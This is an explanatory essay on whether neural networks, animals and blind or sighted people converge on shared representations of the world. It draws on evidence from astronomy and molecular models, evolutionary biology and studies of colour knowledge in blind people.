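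Evidence on whether larger networks agree more is mixed. Agreement rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons, but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3, a family whose smaller models are trained to imitate its largest. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of their later tests, so the trends in those tests look more regular than they are across all the models. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) studied 36 models and found no increase in agreement with size after accounting for width and architecture.

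In all 139 comparisons between a model's representations of two surveys, neighbours matched more often than after shuffling the galaxies, even though the shuffled baseline also used the best-scoring layer. The researchers then tested whether a formula learned from one telescope's images would work on another's. For redshift, formulas tested on the same survey reached an average $R^2$ of 0.50. Formulas applied to the other survey did worse than guessing the average redshift in every case, with a median $R^2$ of −1.43.

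Two representations can have matching neighbours but different internal codes, as the observer who reverses the line of flowers illustrates. They may still have physics in common even though the formula failed. If every infrared image shifted a network's vectors by the same amount, the distances between them would stay the same but the formula would give wrong answers. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately used a strict test that did not correct for such a shift.

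It is also uncertain which properties of the galaxies produce the agreement. Borrell and colleagues removed the directions that encode their three physical properties from pairs of networks given Subaru images. Agreement fell in all 21 pairs, which did not happen when they removed random directions. But when Duraphe and colleagues removed the influence of brightness, colour and redshift, most of the agreement between surveys remained. The networks may therefore also share simpler features of the pictures, such as a galaxy's shape or tilt, which are facts about the world too but can be represented without a model of how galaxies work.

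### Molecules, materials and proteins

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of letters or list the positions of its atoms in space. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models that take such inputs, including models of proteins and general language models. Their main measure of similarity was a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours.

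On a standard collection of small molecules, the representations of models given strings and models given atomic positions were more similar than those of any vision and language models Huh and colleagues compared. Language models given the strings matched the 3D models about as closely as specialised string models did. For proteins, the similarity between models given amino acid sequences and models given folded structures was nearly twice as high as in the best cross-modal cases for small molecules.

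These inputs are close to the one-to-one sensors in the argument from co-occurrence. The molecules in the collection were near their most stable shapes, so a string that records which atoms are bonded largely determines the shape. For proteins, evidence suggests that large sequence models learn the rules of folding, which would let them infer much of the structure from the sequence. High agreement in these cases supports the prediction that different descriptions with nearly the same information lead to similar representations. It is less relevant to comparing a bee with a person, because their eyes lose different information.

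Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately also had representations more similar to those of the best model. The MACE-OFF family of models was an exception on small molecules, where it performed well but its representations had little in common with those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and note that it did much worse than one of the leading models on a broader test. This resembles the exemption Huh and colleagues make for specialized models.

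Models with very different designs also had similar estimates for the number of dimensions they need to describe a collection. The estimates were about 5 for the small molecules and about 8 to 10 for the more varied collections. Natural abstractions should have few dimensions, as these representations do, but two models can use the same number of dimensions to describe different things.

On materials like those in their training data, strong models had formed similar representations, while weak models' representations had differed from one another. When the models were tested on larger, mostly organic molecules, far from the training data, nearly all of them made large errors. Surprisingly, their representations became more alike in overall arrangement, although they agreed less about which molecules were near neighbours. The models had collapsed onto similar representations that left out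 important chemical information.

High agreement between two learners can come from shared ignorance, so it is evidence of a common model of reality only if both also perform well on the items in question. For example, two people who know nothing about beetles might both sort a collection by size, while two specialists disagree about its finer divisions. Among the models, those with the same training data agreed most on familiar materials, while those with the same architecture agreed most on unfamiliar molecules.

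### Whether agreement falls as sensors share less

In the artificial data, agreement clearly falls when a task depends less on what both inputs contain. Real sensors roughly follow the same pattern, with high agreement for strings and atomic positions and low agreement for point clouds and text. But each study used its own items, measure and baseline, and the networks differed in how well they had learned. Shared information seems to limit how much two networks can agree. The gap between OpenShape and the other 3D networks suggests that training determines how close they come to that limit.

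These studies leave many pairs of sensors uncompared. Every astronomical comparison included Subaru's optical images, so none compared infrared images directly with spectra. The networks for sound and 3D shape were compared with ones for text, pictures or video that people had made. None of the studies compared touch with sound, or either with 3D shape, although those comparisons would reduce the role of human language.

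None of these networks received the input of a particular animal either, such as a bat's echoes or images as blurred as a mouse's eyesight. To isolate the effect of such a sensor, researchers would have to record the same scenes for an ordinary vision network, give both networks the same design and tasks, and check that both perform well. They should also estimate beforehand how much the two recordings have in common, for example by testing how well a program can reconstruct one from the other, so that supporters of either view can't explain away a low score afterwards.

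## Shared ancestry and shared training data

If ten species sort objects in the same way because they inherited the habit from one ancestor, the habit may have arisen only once. The ten species are then not ten separate pieces of evidence that this way of sorting suits the world. Neural networks raise the same problem, because many of them learn from the same web pages and some learn from each other. Judging how much evidence their agreement provides requires counting its independent origins, which is often harder than measuring the agreement.

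### Counting origins instead of species

Suppose that a lineage evolves a certain category with probability 0.9 if the structure of the world compels it, and with probability 0.3 if it does not. These figures are only illustrative. Each independent origin is then three times as probable under compulsion as without it, so *m* independent origins favour compulsion by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^m = 3^m$$

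If ten species share the category and each evolved it separately, the evidence favours compulsion by 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. If they inherited it from two ancestors that evolved it separately, the evidence favours compulsion by only 9 to 1. Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 against compulsion would still lean slightly against it after learning of two separate origins, but would favour it by about 5,900 to 1 after learning of ten.

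Lineages that lack the category are evidence against the view that the world compels it. Under the same assumptions, a lineage fails to evolve the category with probability 0.1 if the world compels it and 0.7 if not, so each independent absence divides the odds by seven. A single absence would reduce the odds from 9:1 to about 1.3:1. Absences are hard to establish, however, because an animal may have the category but fail a test that does not suit it.

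Inheritance also adds a little evidence, because lineages can lose traits they don't need, as some cave fish have lost their eyes. A trait that survives for millions of years is probably still useful. Suppose eight lineages could each have lost the category, and each keeps it with probability 0.99 if the world requires it and 0.8 if not. If all eight keep it, the odds that the world requires it rise by a factor of about 5.5, from 9:1 to about 50:1. Ten separate origins would be more than a thousand times stronger evidence.

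### Inherited, convergent and rebuilt from old parts

Biologists call a trait *homologous* in two species if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and *convergent* if it evolved separately in each. An organ can be both, depending on how one describes it. Birds and bats inherited their forelimb bones from a common ancestor, but that ancestor could not fly, so their wings evolved separately.

Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. Yet a gene called *Pax6* helps to start eye development in both groups, and in insects too. When biologists switched on the mouse version of the gene in parts of a fly that normally have no eyes, the fly grew eye tissue there, with the facets of a fly's eye rather than a mouse's lens. The common ancestor of these animals presumably had the gene and perhaps some simple light-sensitive cells, and its descendants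 later used the gene to build very different eyes.

Biologists call the reuse of old genetic parts in new organs *deep homology*. Because of it, anyone counting how many times something evolved has to specify the trait. The camera-like eye evolved separately in the lineages of octopuses and humans, but both inherited the role of *Pax6* in eye development from a common ancestor. Similarly, two lineages may have evolved the same category separately, using neurons and learning mechanisms that their common ancestor already had.

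### How biologists correct for relatedness

In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein introduced a method for comparing species without treating relatives as independent. The following invented figures show why it is needed. Species A and B are close relatives, as are C and D, and a researcher wants to know whether animals that eat more kinds of food learn more categories:

| Species | Kinds of food | Categories learned |
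|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 11 |
| D | 11 | 10 |

Across the four species, the two traits correlate at 0.97. But nearly all of that correlation comes from one ancient split that separated A and B from C and D. Within each pair, the species that eats more kinds of food learns fewer categories.

Felsenstein's method replaces the four species with three *independent contrasts*, one for each split in the family tree. If the traits drift at random, typical differences grow with the square root of time, so the method divides each difference by the square root of the time that the two lineages have spent evolving apart:

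$$\text{contrast} = \frac{x_i - x_j}{\sqrt{t_i + t_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the values of one trait in the two lineages, and $t_i$ and $t_j$ are how long each has evolved separately. Suppose the close relatives in each pair split one million years ago and the two pairs split from each other 100 million years ago. Within each pair, the two traits have contrasts of 0.71 in size but opposite sign. For the ancient split, both contrasts are about 0.57, after a small allowance for uncertainty about the ancestors, and have the same sign. The correlation across the three contrasts is about −0.51, so the correction reverses the apparent relationship.

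When a species either has a trait or lacks it, researchers can map the trait onto the family tree and estimate how many times it arose. If crows and monkeys share a number code, for example, the estimate depends on whether lizards, turtles and crocodiles also have it. If most of them do, the simplest explanation is that the code arose once and was inherited. If none do, it more likely arose twice.

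Related species often live in similar ways, so it can be hard to tell whether a similarity between them comes from inheritance or from shared needs. Bosch and colleagues cite a finding that brain connectivity patterns reflect the evolutionary relationships between animals, and infer that evolutionary distance predicts how similar two species' representations are. They count this as evidence that differences between species are systematic. But it also means that similar representations in two closely related species are weak evidence for either view of convergence.

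### The forebrains of birds and mammals

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. The *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain, processes sensory information in birds, mammals and reptiles through three kinds of excitatory neuron (neurons that make others more active). The first kind receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. The second integrates these signals, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. Some researchers concluded from this resemblance that all three groups had inherited the circuit.

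Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tested this by comparing how the circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. They injected chick embryos with a substance that marks newly formed neurons, at three stages between the fourth and ninth days of development, then checked where the marked neurons had settled. They compared the order in which neurons formed in two of the chick's circuits with the known order in mice.

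In one of these chick circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus formed first, whereas in mice other neurons of the cortex form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse's cortex become integrators, but the last ones to form in the corresponding part of the chick's pallium did not join the circuit. This chick circuit and the mouse circuit also grow from different regions of the embryonic pallium. The neurons in the chick's other circuit formed in a third order.

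The results for gene activity were more mixed. Excitatory neurons had developed along different paths in chicks and mice. The one clear similarity was between neurons in the chick's mesopallium and some deep neurons in the mouse's cortex. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active, were much more alike. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025) reached a similar result for inhibitory neurons by comparing the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses.

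Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals evolved separately and came to do similar work. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt because the wings evolved separately from the same inherited forelimb, much as the circuits evolved separately but share conserved inhibitory neurons.

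The conclusion assumes that an inherited circuit keeps its developmental programme. The researchers' earlier work supports this assumption by showing that neurons in the cerebellum, another part of the brain, form in a closely matching order across several species. But some biologists classify neurons by their gene activity, whatever their embryonic origin, and would count the similarity between the mesopallium and the deep cortex as inherited. The gecko also complicates the conclusion, because one of its two circuits develops in the mammalian order and the other in the chick's. The common ancestor may therefore already have had a circuit of the mammalian kind. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) describes the homologies of the pallium as long debated.

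Rueda-Alaña and colleagues simulated the growth of both circuits to find out why such different sequences might produce similar results. They added neurons in the order and at the rates they had inferred for each species. Networks grown in these orders scored higher than networks grown in shuffled orders on a mathematical measure of their structure. The researchers take this as a sign that similar functional demands shaped both circuits, which defenders of either view of convergence would expect. This evidence is modest because the measure does not test how well a circuit handles sights or sounds.

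### One origin for place, perhaps two for number

These findings bear only indirectly on the number-tuned neurons that crows and monkeys share. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied sensory circuits, but the crows' number neurons are in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region that combines information from several senses. According to *Conscious birds* (2025), only the sensory areas of the bird pallium have layers and columns like those of the mammalian cortex. The crows' number neurons are therefore in tissue that looks less like mammalian cortex than the crows' visual areas do, which makes a separate origin for the number circuit more plausible.

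However, an ability can have a single origin even if different animals now use separate circuits for it. Several kinds of fish can learn to choose displays by the number of items on them, so the common ancestor of birds and mammals may already have been able to judge number. Birds and mammals could both have inherited that ability and later evolved different circuits for it.

A second origin is also weaker evidence for compulsion when the trait arises easily. Number tuning may arise easily, since it appears even in artificial networks with random weights. If the probability of the trait arising without compulsion is 0.8 instead of 0.3, two separate origins favour compulsion by only about 1.3 to 1.

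Place codes are a clearer case of inheritance. The place cells of rats and bats are in the hippocampus, which develops from the same part of the pallium in mammals, birds and reptiles. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared cells from chickens, mice and reptiles in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025). They found that the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus had changed little, while those elsewhere in the pallium had diverged considerably. Place cells in a bird's hippocampus would therefore be weak evidence that place codes evolved more than once. The structure of the world may still force animals to represent places, but comparisons among mammals, birds and reptiles are a poor way to show it.

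### Insects and octopuses

The last common ancestor of insects, octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. Biologists disagree about how complex its nervous system was, but it was certainly much simpler than the brain of a bee, an octopus or a crow. A category that all three share could therefore have arisen three times separately, in which case the illustrative figures would give odds of 27 to 1.

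Bees, electric fish, dolphins and bats can all identify objects through at least one sense other than sight, but three of the four are vertebrates and may have inherited the category of a solid object from a common ancestor. If so, the four animals provide at most two independent origins of that category, rather than four. An octopus that passed the same tests of shape by sight and touch would be stronger evidence of independent origins than another mammal, although it would share some ancient genes with the other animals, including *Pax6*.

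Bats, dolphins and the electric fish *Gnathonemus petersii* share vertebrate ancestry, but bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately, and the fish's electric sense evolved separately from both. All three lineages had to connect their new sense to information about objects. This is good evidence that animals can get such information from very different signals and that it is useful to them. It is weaker evidence that a new sense would by itself lead to the category of object, because vertebrate brains may already have had a representation of objects, perhaps built from sight and touch, that the new signals could feed into.

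### What AI systems have in common

A neural network inherits no genes, so in one respect it is a more independent learner than any animal. Bosch and colleagues point out that people, mice and various models all have detectors for edges at particular angles, which are an efficient way to encode natural images when energy is limited. People and mice may have inherited theirs from a common ancestor, but a network that learns such detectors did not. Networks do, however, have common sources of other kinds:

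| Common source | How it can produce agreement | How researchers could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pictures and text come from the same sites and cover the same topics | Use collections gathered separately for different purposes |
| Captions | A person looking at the picture decides what to mention | Pair recordings by time and place instead |
| Photographs | People choose the subject, the angle and the moment | Use automatic recordings |
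| Architecture and training method | Similar networks favour similar features | Vary the design and the learning rule |
| Outputs of other models | One model learns another's judgements | Exclude model-written data and models trained to imitate others |

Captions are the most direct link between vision and language. A model trained only on text never processes a picture, but many of the sentences it learns from were written by people looking at one. Those people named the objects, skipped most of the background and described what they thought a reader would care about. When a vision model groups pictures as the text does, it may be matching the world or what people notice in photographs. Koepke and colleagues used captions from Gemini in some tests, which adds another link because Gemini had already learned to connect pictures with words.

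Photographs reflect human choices even without captions. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022) describes the pictures in ImageNet, a standard training collection, as relatively close and centred views of objects. Because the photographer has already framed the object, a network trained on these pictures does not have to find it first.

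Recording equipment adds another human influence. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary cameras record only the light people can see, usually from about the height of a person's eyes, and that image compression discards details people rarely notice. Audio recordings typically contain 44,100 or 48,000 samples a second, to suit human ears. At 44,100 samples a second, a recording can represent frequencies only up to about 22,000 hertz, and many bats call well above that. A network trained on standard recordings would miss most of what such a bat hears.

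Because of these common sources, a large number of models can amount to much less evidence than it seems. If *n* measurements correlate with one another at ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 vision models. If a common source made such models' results correlate at 0.5, they would count as about two independent models, and at 0.1 as about nine. Adding models from the same source can never raise the number above 1/ρ. These correlations are hypothetical, but they show why one network with a truly different history can be worth more than a hundred new members of familiar families.

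### Varying one source at a time

The best way to find out which common source matters is to change one and hold the others fixed. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) did this with vision networks in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, measuring how well each network could predict activity in scans of the high-level visual areas of people's brains. An earlier version of the work, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, covered 224 networks, chosen so that researchers could compare ones that differed in one main respect.

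When other factors were the same, networks with very different architectures predicted brain activity about equally well. So did networks with very different objectives, such as learning from images alone and learning to match images with text. The choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

This favours shared data over shared design as the reason networks agree with brains. But networks can agree without training on the same images, since Chen and Bonner found some common dimensions even among networks trained on different sets of photographs. It is also unclear why the images matter. A richer collection may help because it covers more of the world, which would fit the Platonic hypothesis, or because its pictures resemble what people look at, which would fit the Umwelt hypothesis.

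Conwell and colleagues found that many of the networks they tested predicted the brain equally well even though their representations clearly differed, which suggests that the standard methods for linking networks to brains are too flexible. These methods commonly fit a separate set of weights for each part of the brain, so equal scores do not show that networks with different architectures and objectives have the same similarity space.

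The training objective seems to affect how closely vision networks agree with language. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Luo and colleagues, who compared vision networks with word vectors based on which words occur together in text. Networks that learned from images without labels matched the word vectors better than networks trained to assign human labels. If labels were the main source of agreement, removing them should have lowered it. One likely explanation is that a network trained on a fixed list of labels can discard whatever it doesn't need to assign them, while a network trained without labels keeps more of the picture's content. The images still came from people, so the result rules out only one way human choices could create agreement.

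Networks with different architectures may also share biases that make their representations similar. *Representation Biases* (2026) reports that several types of network represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, and that this bias generally persists under different training algorithms and settings. According to the paper, the bias could distort comparisons between AI models and brains.

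The effect on an alignment score can be large. Suppose two networks each represent two features, one simple and one complex. They share the simple feature, but their complex features are unrelated. If both features vary equally in each network, CKA is 0.5. If the simple feature has nine times the variance of the complex one, CKA rises to 81/82, or about 0.99, because the simple feature now dominates the score. The networks still share only one of their two features.

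### Agreement on wrong answers

Shared mistakes can be better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers. Two students who both write that Paris is the capital of France may have learned it anywhere, but if both misspell an obscure name in the same way, one probably copied from the other or both used the same faulty book. Biologists reason similarly about broken genes. People and monkeys cannot make vitamin C because they inherited the same damaged gene from a common ancestor, while guinea pigs lost the ability separately, through different damage to that gene.

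The same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions. If they also chose at random among the three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on about 13. If they instead give the same wrong answer on 100, the facts cannot explain why they agree, because those answers are false.

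Two models could still make the same errors without a common source. Some questions are harder than others, which increases the number that both models get wrong. Researchers can allow for this by looking only at the questions both models get wrong and checking whether the models choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, even to a learner with a different history. To test for that, researchers could give the same questions to people who are unlikely to have encountered the suspected source. If those people avoid the option that the models choose, the models probably took it from their data or from each other.

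Some models learn from other models. Developers often train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, and web text now includes model-written text. A model trained on another's outputs should count as its descendant, even if the two have different architectures. Its agreement with the original shows that the original's categories can be learned, but not that another learner would have found them independently.

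### Common data as a record of the world

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that shared training data is a record of the world. People write "mountain", "trail" and "camping" close together because those things occur together on hiking trips. Ramidi and Scharp, who take this example from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, describe a causal chain from patterns in things, through people's experience of them, to patterns in words. Patterns in photographs also come from patterns in things. On this account, a common source does not make the agreement misleading, because the world partly shaped that source.

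The reply is right that shared data should not reduce the evidence to nothing. On the illustrative figures, a single origin still favours compulsion by 3 to 1. Inherited categories are also some evidence, since the ancestors that passed them on had to survive in the same physical world. But a hundred models that learned from one record are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

The record is also selective. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, because readers already know it, but they may well mention that one is green. A camera records the color either way. Human habits can therefore lower the agreement between text and pictures in some places and raise it in others. Ramidi and Scharp attribute the common structure to patterns in the world *as people experience it*, and they leave open whether it would hold for creatures with other bodies or on other planets.

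Their account of the causal chain suggests a way to weaken the link that captions create between images and text. They cite a study by Murugaboopathy and colleagues that compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with descriptions that a language model produced from memory, without seeing the images. No photographer chose what the images show. After a statistical method had found the directions in which the vectors for the images and the descriptions varied together, their median similarity was about 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. This gives some support to the view that images and text can agree without captions. However, the method is designed to find agreement, and the language model still learned about those places from what people had written.

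### What an independent test requires

An independent test would need at least two learners whose similarities do not come from a common maker. In practice, this involves several conditions:

- The training data for at least one learner should come from recordings that people did not select, label or describe.
- The learners should not share pretrained parts, and neither should have learned from the other's outputs or from paired examples.
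- Researchers should match the test items by a physical fact, such as the time and place of a recording, and not by a description.
- Both learners should perform well on the items, so that they do not agree merely because both are ignorant.

Ramidi and Scharp propose two kinds of study that would meet some of these conditions. In the first, researchers build a virtual world, record sights and sounds from it, and check whether separately trained networks recover the factors that generated both. The researchers know those factors exactly, and can add noise to one kind of recording or reduce what it covers. But people design the virtual world, and may fill it with distinct objects because that is how people see the real one.

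The second proposal is to compare models with other species. Primates are convenient but closely related to people. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Cichy and colleagues in which people and macaques saw the same 92 pictures of objects. Pictures that produced similar signals in the human brain also tended to produce similar activity in neurons of the macaque visual cortex. Shared ancestry is enough to explain such a match. Bees or octopuses would be more informative, particularly if researchers compared them with a network trained on automatic recordings.

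Several existing comparisons come close to an independent test, but each leaves something shared:

| Comparison | What makes it partly independent | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Number-tuned neurons in crows and monkeys | Their sensory circuits probably evolved separately | A common ancestor, inhibitory neurons and the use of sight |
| Networks given images or spectra of galaxies | Different instruments recorded the galaxies, and nobody had to describe them | Most of the image networks had learned from everyday pictures or text |
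| Models given strings or atomic positions of molecules | The match does not depend on how molecules look to people | The two descriptions contain nearly the same information |
| Networks given artificial data | Researchers control exactly what the inputs share | Researchers also choose the features and the task |

If a suitable third learner became available, its scores could help to separate the influence of the world from that of human habits. Suppose the distances in each of two models are the sum of a part due to the world, a part due to human habits and a part peculiar to the model. If the parts are unrelated and their variances *w*, *h* and *e* add up to 1, the two models' distances correlate at

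$$r_{\text{models}} = w + h$$

A third learner that shared the part due to the world but not the part due to human habits would correlate with each model at only *w*. If the models correlated with each other at 0.5 and with this learner at 0.3, human habits would account for 0.2 of the models' agreement. This works only if the third learner receives as much information about the items as the models do. A bee, for example, cannot distinguish many shades of red, which would also lower its correlation with the models. Without a correction for that, the calculation would overstate the effect of human habits.

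## What people born without a sense share with others

A person born blind and a sighted neighbour share a species, a culture and usually a language, and differ mainly in one sense. Comparing them can show which parts of a similarity space depend on that sense. It cannot show that a category arose twice, because both people have the same ancestors. Deafness allows a similar comparison for hearing. Colour is the strictest test, because only sight can detect it.

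### The colour circle without colour

When sighted people judge how similar colours are, their answers form a circle that runs from red through yellow, green, blue and violet back to red. *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) tested whether people who had never seen a colour would arrange colour names in the same way. Of the 48 students in the study, 16 had been totally blind since early infancy, 16 had lost their sight at around 15, and 16 could see. Each student ranked all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity, and Marmor used multidimensional scaling to turn the rankings into a map.

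All three groups produced a circle. The students born blind followed the order of the spectrum, except that they swapped gold with yellow and purple with violet. But the circle accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation in their judgements, compared with 72 per cent for those who had lost their sight later and 79 per cent for the sighted. Among those born blind, the figure ranged from 8 to 83 per cent for individuals, so some had learned the circle about as well as sighted people, while others had learned very little of it.

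Other samples gave different results. In an earlier report that Marmor describes, six people born blind produced only two clusters, warm colours and cool colours. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, placed all of their totally blind participants outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Saysani (2017), in *How the Blind “See” Colour*, again found an approximate circle. The groups are so small, and individuals vary so much, that a few participants can determine whether the average looks like a circle.

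Ten of Marmor's 16 blind students reported that they had not used or thought of the spectrum, and their colour circle was no worse than that of the five who had. They mentioned learning about colours from conversations about rubies, sunsets or how to dress. They had therefore learned from language how similar colours they could not see are to one another, much as the language models in Huh and colleagues' colour test learned a roughly human arrangement of colour words from text.

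Marmor distinguishes knowing how colour names relate to one another from knowing which things they apply to. Blind people can learn the first, but if they gained sight they could not point to the red patch. The distances between names would not be enough to identify it. If the nine names were evenly spaced around a circle, rotating the circle, with or without flipping it, would give 18 ways to match names to colours without changing any distance. Alfonso Caramazza, quoted in BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who’ve never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019), compares a blind person's knowledge of red to anyone's knowledge of justice. Brain scans he made with Ella Striem-Amit and others supported the comparison.

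### Colours as seen and colours as named

People with red–green colour-blindness can have two similarity spaces for colour, one for colour names and one for the colours they see. In Shepard and Cooper's study, they produced the full colour circle when given only the names, but the circle collapsed along its red–green dimension when they saw the colours. Saysani found the same collapse with plain coloured cards, and printing each colour's name on its card restored much of the missing dimension. When colour-blind participants only heard the names, their results did not differ significantly from those of people with normal colour vision.

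Asking people about colour words can make their colour vision seem more alike than it is. Similarly, a language model's ratings of colour words may match human ratings without showing how a system that learned from camera images would group the colours.

Language seems to pass on looser associations too, though less reliably. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. In Saysani's *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019), people born blind matched musical tones to colour names much as sighted people did, except that they did not distinguish red from green.

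### What animals look like

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested knowledge of particular things. They asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The similarity of two animals was the share of a group that put them in the same pile. The last column of the table is a score that rises when sighted people describe their piles in fewer words and agree on those words:

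| Property | Correlation between the groups | Average sighted person with the sighted group | Average blind person with the sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, although colour is the easiest property to put into words. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Blind participants were also more likely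 to say that sharks have scales, which can be inferred from the fact that sharks are fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

The argument has a gap because Kim and colleagues measured how easily people can describe an animal's colour, not how often they mention it. Speakers may leave out colours that everyone around them can see, just as writers tend not to mention that bananas are yellow. The researchers knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes, but they did not test this.

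Blind and sighted participants agreed more on coarse structure than on fine structure. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows. When sorting animals by shape, both groups separated birds, sea animals and land mammals, but only sighted participants separated gorillas, bears and sloths from pigs and sheep. Vision and language models show the same pattern of agreement, but here it appears between people with the same kind of brain and the same culture.

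Blind people may also know a fact about colour but give it little weight. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind and sighted people's similarity judgements for common objects correlated at more than 0.88. But even blind participants who knew that bananas are yellow gave less weight to colour than sighted participants did. The two groups shared some information but relied on it differently, as the finches and people did with pitch and formants.

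### Reasoning about colour

Blind people do much better when they can work out a colour's role. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Both groups understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). Both also expected two stop signs to match more often than two cars, because a stop sign's colour serves a function. According to Emma Barratt of BPS Research Digest, blind participants could reason this way about new objects, which they could not have done by recalling facts.

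Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, extended the comparison to a language model. They asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects formed 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, whose colours are meant to attract children, and an instruction manual, which has no such need for them. The second column below correlates the differences within pairs, so it tests finer judgements:

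| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The first column averages the correlations of individual people and the second uses group averages, so only figures in the same column are comparable. In the finer test, GPT-4 resembled blind people more than sighted people. That would make sense if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned about colour from words, but 30 pairs are too few to be confident in the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.23 correlation is roughly −0.14 to 0.54, which includes the correlation between blind and sighted people.

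Blind participants tended to explain their estimates by what an object's makers wanted, while sighted participants often mentioned objects they owned. GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", although a text-only model has never seen a manual. Sighted people wrote most of its training text. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that this version learned nothing from images.

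The result fits other evidence that text contains much sensory structure. Hauptman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Marjieh and colleagues reporting that large language models predict human sensory judgements in six modalities. But models can also pick up writers' habit of mentioning unusual colours. According to the same review of earlier work, some smaller models call bananas green. GPT-4 made a different kind of error, rating scrapbooking tape as far more colourful than people did.

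Larger training sets may help with such facts more than with other kinds of agreement. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain activity during language processing almost as well as models trained on billions. Giving Hauptman and colleagues' task to models trained on 100 million words would show how much a learner could infer about colour from the amount of language a person hears.

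### Categories in the visual cortex

Brain scans provide evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. In sighted people, parts of the ventral temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, respond most strongly to particular categories, such as faces or scenes. For *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017), van den Hurk, Van Baelen and Op de Beeck played sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and objects to 14 people born blind. The activity patterns in this region differed between all four categories, and the researchers could use them to predict the categories from brain activity in 20 sighted people. In *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (2020), Mattioni and colleagues found that a sound's category explained such patterns in blind people better than acoustic features like pitch.

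The experiment with sounds did not show a face area in individual blind people. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* (Ratan Murty et al., 2020) looked for one by scanning people while they touched 3D-printed faces and other objects. The study included 15 people born blind and 15 sighted people, according to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*. In individual blind participants, touching faces activated the lateral fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have an area that responds to the sight of faces.

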